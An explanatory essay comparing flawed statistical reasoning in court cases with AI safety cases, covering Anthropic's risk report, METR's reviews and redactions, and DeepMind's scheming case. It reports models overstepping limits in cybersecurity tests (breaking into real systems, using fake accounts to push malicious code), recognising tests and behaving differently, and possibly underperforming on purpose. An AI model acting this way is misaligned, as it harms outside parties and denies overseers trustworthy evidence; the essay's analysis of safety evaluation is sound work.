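| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | An assessment of what the models could do without anyone noticing |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misalignment that Anthropic has already found |
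| 3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models; experience with adversarially designed training; how Anthropic trained these models; tests of their alignment |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in some contexts is low | An assessment of how likely and how harmful it would be |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Monitoring and blocking measures, with separate arguments for reversible harm, irreversible harm, deliberate underperformance and use outside the company |
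| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Monitoring and blocking measures |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough | Its list of routes to catastrophe |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A separate argument about people who might cause it on purpose |

For most of these routes, a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, able to do serious harm, and able to get past the safeguards. Claim 1 is an inability argument, claims 2 to 4 are about misalignment, and claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards. Claim 7 is the only one that covers threats Anthropic overlooked, so it serves the purpose that a complete list of causes would have served in *The Popi M*.

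Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against unknown, pervasive misalignment. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For that threat, the conclusion depends mostly on claims 1 and 3.

Claim 3 is stronger than any of the four claims that support it. Anthropic calls this kind of misalignment "very unlikely" in Claim 3, but only "unlikely" in two of the supporting claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if no single error would undermine them all, as with two independent witnesses. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the tests of the new models also depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment.

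Suppose each of the four lines of evidence is certain to look reassuring if a model is aligned, and has a 1 in 3 chance of looking reassuring if it is not. If the four are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 81 in favour of alignment. If there is also a 20% chance that a misaligned model would fool all four at once, the ratio falls below 5.

Anthropic acknowledges that this could happen if models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and badly elsewhere. Anthropic lists three other limitations of its argument: covert capabilities may be stronger than they seem, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

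The safeguards include software that looks for suspicious behaviour after it happens, and measures that can stop an action before it does harm, such as isolating a model from other systems. According to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of these safeguards and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR announced in March 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, lists disclosures that bear on the same claims. On one occasion, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to graders, making that reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions.

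The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A favourable verdict from Claude would be weak evidence for claim 3, because a misaligned model could give one too.

### METR's review of October 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on alignment training and safeguards. They therefore relied on claim 1 in the chart much more than on claims 2 to 6.

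They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. This is compatible with their best guess. Someone can be 80% sure that the risk is low and still say that nobody has shown this to the standard that a possible catastrophe requires.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company has good security reasons to hide weaknesses in its monitoring but little reason to hide strengths. Honest redaction can therefore make the public version look stronger than the full one, and readers should allow for this even if they trust the company.

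Evidence about Mythos 5's behaviour also came from outside Anthropic. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

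The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off. The tests therefore give more evidence about the model's tendencies than about whether safeguards would have stopped it. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being tested. If a misaligned model that detected the test would have behaved just as well, the improvement is not evidence that the newer models are aligned.

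### Why the grounds matter for the next model

Two people can agree about the risk from one model and disagree greatly about the next. For a threat that requires all three conditions, the risk is:

risk = probability of misalignment × probability that a misaligned model is capable enough × probability that safeguards then fail

In this invented example, two assessors reach the same figure for today's model by different routes. The last column shows the risk from a successor that is certainly capable enough, if nothing else changes:

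| Main reason for thinking the risk is low | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk today | Risk from the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and safeguards | 1% | 20% | 25% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Limited capability | 10% | 1% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |

The two assessors' estimates of the successor's risk differ 20-fold, but a reader who knows only that both consider today's risk low cannot tell. METR's reasoning resembles that in the second row, so its agreement about the July models gives little reassurance about more capable ones. The true gap may be wider, because a more capable model may also be better at passing alignment tests and evading monitors, which would raise the other two probabilities as well.

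It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR was judging research ability rather than the ability to do covert harm, but no test can establish an upper limit on an ability if the model passes it too easily.

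For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own. A reviewer who can no longer find a model's limits by testing it depends more on what the developer chooses to share.

METR had already agreed with Anthropic's conclusion once that year while rejecting the evidence for it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

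METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. That was good evidence about Opus 4.6, but the survey would have been just as unreliable for the next model.

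METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and had missed the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found that this speed-up was probably under way.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. According to Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements. It still rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models had not reached the threshold for extra safeguards.

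METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

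The public statement was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but equally consistent with 1.3. A reader could not have known that the estimate was so close to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the acceleration might already have crossed it. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

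METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

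Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis found that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it was.

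METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the increase was due to AI.

The August and November figures are easy to confuse because both are close to two. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR's November estimate compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. The November figure therefore does not show that the August statement was false. The private report is better evidence that the public statement was misleading.

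A third, much larger figure comes from informal polls on the company's messaging system, where staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may not produce anything useful.

### What METR could see and what readers could not

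Anthropic decided what to show METR, but the terms varied:

| METR publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Information from Anthropic, an interview and a few tests | Could review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
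| Assessment of AI-accelerated research, November 2026 | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR did the September evaluation without payment and approved the final text. In October it made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions.

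For the November assessment, METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. Brinsa writes that METR controlled its methods and conclusions and received more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records and staff to learn what those models could do.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely. According to METR, the company said it had removed confidential details that might help competitors speed up their work. METR had the right to say where Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing, whereas the jury in *R v T* did not know that the footwear examiner's calculation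 was missing.

They still could not check how METR had interpreted that evidence. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might have concluded from the same material that research was 1.3 times as fast, or three times as fast. METR acknowledged that the redactions made readers rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

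Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions instead. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said after the November assessment that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

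This reason is plausible, since evidence of what makes research faster may also show how to speed it up. But only someone who has read the hidden passages can judge whether the reason justifies each redaction. Anthropic (2025) states that it let METR see all the redacted text in the first risk report and invited METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In November 2026 METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

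Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

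METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate" or to reveal that Anthropic was less sure in the private version than in the public one. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR could not compel Anthropic to hand over a document or withdraw a model, and an evaluator that depends on a company's permission may hesitate to risk losing it. METR also said after its first review that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game them.

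On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators had moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require some redactions. The new terms remove the veto that applied to the October review but keep Anthropic's power to require redactions, which it used heavily in November.

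Preparing for outside review had already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August noticed that the search had overlooked a set of records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

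## Which court lessons carry over to AI safety cases and which do not

Most of the faults that judges and scholars found in these court cases can also occur in an AI safety case. The lessons about who should do the calculations carry over less well, because safety reviewers have a different question to answer than a court does and usually hear from only one side.

| Case | Form of the argument | Main fault | Who found it | Corresponding fault in an AI safety case |
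|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People v Collins* | Product of six frequencies | Invented figures for overlapping features | Supreme Court of California | Multiplying guessed failure rates for safeguards that can fail together |
| *R v Clark* | Squared risk of one cot death | Assumed independence; no comparison with double murder | Statisticians, then appeal judges | Counting two tests separately when one blind spot could spoil both |
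| *R v Adams* | Bayes' theorem explained to a jury | Precise answers from guessed inputs | Court of Appeal | Publishing a confidence figure based on guesses |
| *R v T* | Likelihood ratio for a shoe mark | Doubtful data; undisclosed calculation | A defence expert and the Court of Appeal | Publishing a conclusion without the evidence behind it |
| *The Popi M* | Ruling out other causes | Ignored unknown causes | House of Lords | Blaming a low score on inability without considering deliberate underperformance |
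| Breda Six | One probability for the main evidence | Guessed inputs; neglected dependence | A court-appointed reviewer, then the judges | Giving one overall figure that another team might not reproduce |
| Simonshaven | Several models of one killing | Results that changed with the analyst's choices | The analysts and other scholars | Reaching a conclusion that one debatable assumption could reverse |

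Four faults recur: inputs not backed by data, dependencies the analyst left out, an incomplete list of alternatives, and working that isn't shown. Outsiders found versions of all four in a Google DeepMind safety case.

### The same faults in DeepMind's argument

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company said a model would need both stealth as good as the best humans' and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It concluded from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

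Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

The reviewers found almost no evidence for one important premise, that people working under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described the support for it as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph about how well oversight of employees had worked in the past. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

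CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe. Both were accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a dangerous change, but not how easily a saboteur could get one through.

The reviewers also thought the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed, which could have lowered its scores for both abilities at once.

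Another weakness was that the list of alternatives may have been incomplete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that DeepMind divided situational awareness into three parts without giving evidence that there were only three. If there is a fourth, a model could do badly on the first three and still have the awareness that matters. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, makes a similar complaint that Anthropic's first risk report, which was 104 pages long, left out some risks. It proposes adding a section called "Risks Not Considered" to explain each omission.

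The reviewers also could not see much of DeepMind's working. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If DeepMind had done a full hazard analysis, it had not published one. These gaps are less serious than the omission in *R v T*, where a man's liberty depended on the hidden calculation. DeepMind's paper may have been only a research exercise, and the company released its tests for others to use.

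### Scope mattered more than audience

In *Adams*, the English judges worried most about confusing jurors. The Breda judges had no jury and had an expert to help them, but they still rejected the calculation, even though Dutch courts accept Bayesian assessments of individual forensic findings. So the method may not be safe just because professionals are using it.

According to Science News' *Courts’ use of statistics should be put on trial*, Fenton and colleagues found that Bayesian methods had little effect on legal practice outside paternity cases. Paternity cases often depend on one genetic test backed by good data. Courts therefore seem to have cared more about a calculation's scope and data quality than about who would hear it, although this pattern comes from a few rulings in very different legal systems.

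A safety case resembles a whole criminal case more than a single blood test. A regulator can hire statisticians, so the objection about confusion largely disappears, as Tribe conceded for professional bodies. But a statistician can't supply missing data or judge every kind of evidence. Mackor says no "omniscient" expert exists for a criminal file, and none exists for a safety case that covers hacking, human oversight and a model's inner workings. A regulator can at least assemble a team with different skills.

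### Predicting instead of looking back

Trials mostly concern one past event, while a safety case predicts how a system will behave. In *Nulty*, the English Court of Appeal called percentages for past events "illusory" but accepted them for future ones. *McGregor on Damages* (2009) quotes a judgment that makes the same distinction, under which a court can find that a past event happened but can only "evaluate the chance" of a future one.

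The weakest of the English objections therefore does not apply to safety cases. Safety reviewers also should not copy the courts' rule of treating a probable finding as certain, because this hides the remaining doubt.

Predicting whether an AI system will be safe is difficult partly because wide use gives rare failures many chances to occur. If testers see no dangerous behaviour in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because about one in twenty such sets of tests would find nothing at that rate. A billion conversations would then include about 300,000 dangerous ones. Even this calculation assumes that real conversations resemble the tests.

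The facts of a crime are also fixed, so a verdict doesn't become wrong when the defendant later gains a new ability, but a safety case can become wrong as developers change their systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some of the abilities DeepMind said its model lacked also make a product more useful, so the company will be trying to improve them. They want a safety case to list what observations would invalidate it.

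Safety reviewers have a large advantage because they can ask for new evidence. Nobody could examine the hole in the *Popi M*, but a developer can run another test, release a system to a few users first, or withdraw it if something goes wrong. Withdrawal is no longer possible once people can download the model and run it themselves.

### Which mistake is worse

In both criminal trials and AI safety reviews, the side that wants to take the more dangerous step has to justify it. Criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one, so doubt helps the defendant. Doubt should count against releasing an AI system, because a safety regulator may prefer blocking a safe system to releasing a dangerous one.

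The court analogy becomes harmful if we treat the AI system as the defendant and presume it innocent. If a regulator could block a system only after showing that it was at least 95% likely to be dangerous, the regulator would have to allow a system that was 90% likely to be dangerous.

Blocking a safe system can also do harm, for example if it would have helped doctors save lives, so a regulator cannot simply borrow the criminal or civil standard of proof.

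### The missing opponent

In a trial, someone has a strong reason to look for mistakes. An expert working for the defence found the calculation in *R v T*, and Sally Clark's lawyers discovered the missing laboratory results. An AI developer, however, usually writes its safety case alone. Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn that this invites motivated reasoning. A team that hopes to show its model is bad at hacking may choose tasks that fail to bring out the model's skill, even if no one intends to mislead.

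Outsiders can take the opponent's role. DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They wrote three "counter-cases", which argued that DeepMind had relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation that built it.

AI safety researchers have also proposed reviewing a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason to be careful about the format, but somebody still has to argue that the system is dangerous.

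An opponent also needs expertise and access to the evidence. Janet and Malcolm Collins and Sally Clark all had defence lawyers, but the juries still convicted them. Neil and colleagues propose letting each side submit its own Bayesian model, and their method penalises a side for silence. That penalty would be fairer to a developer, who has both the evidence and the burden of proof, than to a defendant. But it would be unfair to an outside critic who was silent only because the company had withheld the data.

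### Evidence that changes during a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a shoe mark stays the same when an examiner looks at it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites British government tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. However, it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

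Other studies cited in both papers found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, so the size of the problem is uncertain. But a developer cannot show that a model rarely notices tests by showing that it rarely mentions them. Unlike a shoe examined as evidence, a model may act differently if it notices the test, as a suspect might in an interview.

### Two readings of the courts' record

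Courts had good reasons to distrust probabilities for whole cases. Nobody has shown that different analysts get similar answers from the same case file. In the Simonshaven case, changing the assumed number of people in the wood could turn an acquittal into a conviction. A laboratory would struggle to get blood test results into court if it could not show that the test was consistent, and a calculated probability of guilt should meet at least the same standard.

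A probability may also be the wrong way to express ignorance. Meester imagines a car accident with two people in the car and no evidence about who was driving. We may have no reason to believe that either particular person was the driver, but their probabilities of having been the driver must still add up to 100%.

Courts can also demand a number when none is justified. Meester challenged a calculation used against Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse whose murder convictions were later overturned. The court told him to provide a better number if he thought this one made no sense. He thinks an expert should sometimes refuse to give a number.

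On the opposite reading, courts rejected a tool that could have exposed their mistakes. Probability theory explains what was wrong with the 1 in 73 million figure in *Clark*. Judges who distrusted calculations still committed the prosecutor's fallacy, in that case and in a Dutch appeal in 2018. Without numbers, judges still have to weigh the evidence, and Mackor writes that Dutch law "does not so much leave the judge free, but rather helpless", because it gives so little guidance on how to weigh it.

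Hampson describes a Swedish case in which a court convicted a man in 2019 of murdering his girlfriend, who had been found dead in a bathtub. An appeal court later overturned the conviction. The first court may have given too little weight to the fact that suicide is far more common than homicide in Sweden. Comparing how common suicide and homicide are could have exposed the problem without a model of the whole case.

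The first reading is more persuasive about final figures, and the second about the questions used to produce them. Hampson and a colleague independently built Bayesian models of the same criminal verdict and found comparing and discussing them particularly useful. Two of DeepMind's reviewers had a similar experience when they asked how probable the test results would be if the company's claims were true, and how probable if they were false. The process helped them examine the evidence, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

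The reviewers chose not to publish exact figures because their estimates were subjective and the evidence overlapped. Instead, they reported "moderate" support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the dangerous abilities in these tests, and only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

These reports come from people who chose to try the method, so they may be more favourable than average. The court record is also a biased sample. *Collins* and *Clark* are famous because somebody found the mistakes, and we don't know how many other calculations were sound or how many verdicts were wrong in cases that didn't use numbers. The cases are therefore a better guide to how calculations fail than to how often they fail.

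Meester also fears that bad calculations will discredit good ones. He already sees signs that Dutch lawyers who have watched courts reject whole-case figures are becoming suspicious of Bayesian reasoning in general. Developers who publish unsupported confidence figures could similarly discredit safety cases.

### Do safety cases help, or only reassure?

AI researchers disagree about whether companies should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, wants companies to instead publish the strongest evidence for and against danger. He thinks that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will distort their judgement, especially if the company would go ahead even without a good argument. His preferred report would not have to conclude how high the risk is.

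He also raises a serious objection to his own proposal. Evidence about AI risk may be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for evidence of danger. A lack of evidence is a reason to stop if the company has to show that its model is safe, but a reason to continue if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

Greenblatt agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, and says they should plausibly try to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. But he expects that making safety cases the main focus would mostly produce bad ones, and he doubts that exposing a bad one would lead to strong action.

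Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases written only to approve a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety", and not to safety cases that engineers build up throughout development. This is a good defence of the method, but it only partly answers Greenblatt, because he is predicting what companies will write under commercial pressure.

Some of the evidence that safety cases help comes from people who have written them. Anthropic prepared detailed safety cases for hypothetical models before it tried one for models it was using. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says that working with real models "really changed our focus quite dramatically". He is describing his own company's project, and an exercise that is useful to researchers does not necessarily lead to safer decisions.

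DeepMind's safety case gives outside evidence of a different benefit. The company set out its argument clearly, so reviewers could identify the premises that lacked support. But the review took about four person-months, and the reviewers did not know whether the argument had affected any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Renaming the document would not settle the dispute. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but it uses them to argue that the risk is low, much as it would use a safety case. A one-sided risk report can also mislead readers. In court, a failed argument has consequences. The owners of the *Popi M* lost their claim, and T's conviction was overturned. But a company that judges its own safety case can publish a weak argument and still release the model.

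## How a regulator or reviewer can read an AI safety argument

The mistakes in the court cases suggest seven checks for anyone judging an AI safety argument. Doing them in order helps, because a reviewer can't tell whether a number is good enough without knowing what claim it supports.

| Step | Question to ask | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and its rivals | What exactly is supposed to be true, and what else could explain the evidence? | "The model is safe." |
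| 2. Trace each number | Who measured this, on what, and how many times? | "Our experts put it at about 10%." |
| 3. Look for shared causes | What single mistake could spoil several items of evidence? | "Two different teams ran the tests." |
| 4. Vary the inputs | How far must the figures move to change the conclusion? | "We changed each figure slightly and the conclusion held." |
| 5. Ask what is missing | Which tests, hazards or explanations did you leave out? | "We reported all the relevant results." |
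| 6. Have someone argue the other side | Who tried to show that the model is dangerous, and what could they see? | "We challenged the argument internally." |
| 7. Allow the answer "not proved" | What happens if the evidence doesn't settle the question? | "Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous." |

An invented example shows how the checks work. A developer wants to release a model and argues that it cannot break into a company's computer network without human help. The developer ran two evaluations, a set of hacking exercises and an attack on a simulated network. Both came back clean, meaning the model failed to break in. Each evaluation misses the capability in 10% of models that have it, and a model that lacks it always gets a clean result.

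Before the evaluations, there was a 20% chance that the model had the capability, so the prior odds were 1 to 4. The developer assumes that the two evaluations make mistakes independently, in which case both would miss the capability 1% of the time:

odds that the model has the capability = 1/4 × 0.01 = 1/400

That is a probability of about 0.25%. The regulator will accept up to 1%, so the developer says that it has proved its case.

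### Fixing the claim

"Cannot break into a network" is a better claim than "is safe", but it is still vague. The reviewer needs to know how well defended the network is, how many attempts the model gets, and which tools it can use. A clearer claim would be that the model, with the tools customers will have, succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts against a network with ordinary defences. The model evaluated must also be the one the developer will release. If the developer trains it further after the evaluations, the results describe a different model.

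Even the clearer claim covers only what the model can do alone, so it doesn't rule out the model making a human hacker much more effective. Similarly, a blood match can show who left a stain without showing who committed the crime.

The reviewer then lists the other possible explanations for the two clean results. The model might have the capability but need better instructions to use it. It might have deliberately underperformed, or the exercises might require different skills than a real attack does. The list should end with "something else", because nobody can be sure it is complete.

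### Tracing the 10%

Suppose the developer measured the miss rates by running each evaluation on 20 models known to have the capability, and each evaluation missed two. A sample this small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If both evaluations miss 30% of capable models, the probability that the new model has the capability is 2.2%, about nine times the developer's figure.

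The 20 models also have to resemble the new one. If they were older models that the developer had trained specifically to hack, their abilities may have been easier to bring out. The choice of comparison group matters here, as it did for the shoe database in *R v T*.

The 20% prior needs a source too. It might come from how quickly earlier models improved at hacking. It should not come from someone who has already seen the clean results, because the calculation would then count those results twice.

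Some numbers hardly affect the conclusion. The developer assumed that a model without the capability always gets clean results. If only 90% of such models got two clean results, the final probability would rise from 0.25% to 0.28%, so the reviewer can spend the time on the miss rate instead.

### Looking for a shared cause

Two teams ran the evaluations, but they gave the model the same prompts, or written instructions. If those prompts fail to bring out the capability, both teams will miss it.

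Suppose that this happens with 5% of capable models. Each evaluation still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining 95% for reasons of its own. If those other misses are independent, then:

chance that both miss = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The chance that both evaluations miss the capability is now about 5.3% instead of 1%. This raises the probability that the model has the capability to about 1.3%, which is above the regulator's limit. Each evaluation is as accurate on its own as before, and the developer's figure was five times too low only because the developer treated the two as independent.

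Another evaluation does not always add much evidence. A third clean result with the same prompts would reduce the probability that the model is capable only from 1.30% to 1.24%. If a new team wrote its own prompts, and its evaluation missed 10% of capable models independently of the other two, a clean result would reduce the probability to 0.13%.

The reviewer can look for shared misses by asking for both evaluations' results on the same capable models. If the developer ran each evaluation on a different set of models, the results can't show whether both miss the same ones. Even if both were run on the same 20 capable models, there is about a one in three chance of seeing no shared misses despite the weakness in the prompts. The developer would need 56 capable models for a 95% chance of seeing at least one shared miss.

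Few developers will have that many, so the reviewer also has to ask what the evaluations have in common. Shared software, exercises copied from the same source, or the same AI system grading both could have the same effect as shared prompts. In a good answer, the developer lists these shared elements and identifies which ones it has tested separately.

### Varying the inputs

The 5% for shared misses is a guess, and so is the prior. The reviewer can calculate the probability that the model has the capability for a range of both:

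| Capable models that both evaluations miss because of the prompts | If the prior is 5% | If the prior is 20% | If the prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.45% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0.52% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

If the evaluations are independent, the developer meets the 1% limit with any prior up to about 50%, so reviewers have little reason to argue about the prior. If the prompts cause 5% of capable models to escape both evaluations, the developer meets the limit only with a prior below about 16%. With a prior of 20%, the developer exceeds the limit once the prompts cause more than about 3.6% of capable models to escape both, and a trial with 20 models cannot distinguish that rate from 5%.

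Changing one input at a time can make an argument look more robust than it is, as it did with the Simonshaven network. Halving the prior, the miss rate and the share of models that escape because of the prompts gives a probability of about 0.3%, while doubling all three gives 6.9%. The reviewer should therefore ask which errors are likely to occur together. A developer that is too optimistic about its prompts may also be too optimistic about its miss rate.

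### Asking what is missing

The developer reported two evaluations, but it may have run more. Suppose it ran five independent ones and published the two that looked best. A model with the capability would get at least two clean results out of five about 8% of the time, so the probability that this model has it would be 2.0% instead of 0.25%. If one of the other three evaluations recorded a break-in, the claim is false.

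The reviewer should ask for a list of every evaluation the developer started, including those it abandoned, and the reason for leaving any out. A list made before the results came in is better evidence than one made afterwards.

A safety argument can omit possible explanations as well as results. If a model with this capability had a 10% chance of deliberately failing both evaluations, the probability that the model being reviewed has the capability would rise from 1.3% to about 3.6%. The evaluations cannot rule out deliberate failure, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

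When a company withholds text from its safety argument, the reviewer should ask whether the conclusion depends on that text and whether anyone independent has read it. The argument should also include the conditions under which it expires, such as the company giving the model new tools.

### Arguing the other side

Somebody should now try to show that the model can break into a network. One confirmed success would refute the developer's claim, however small the calculated probability of a break-in.

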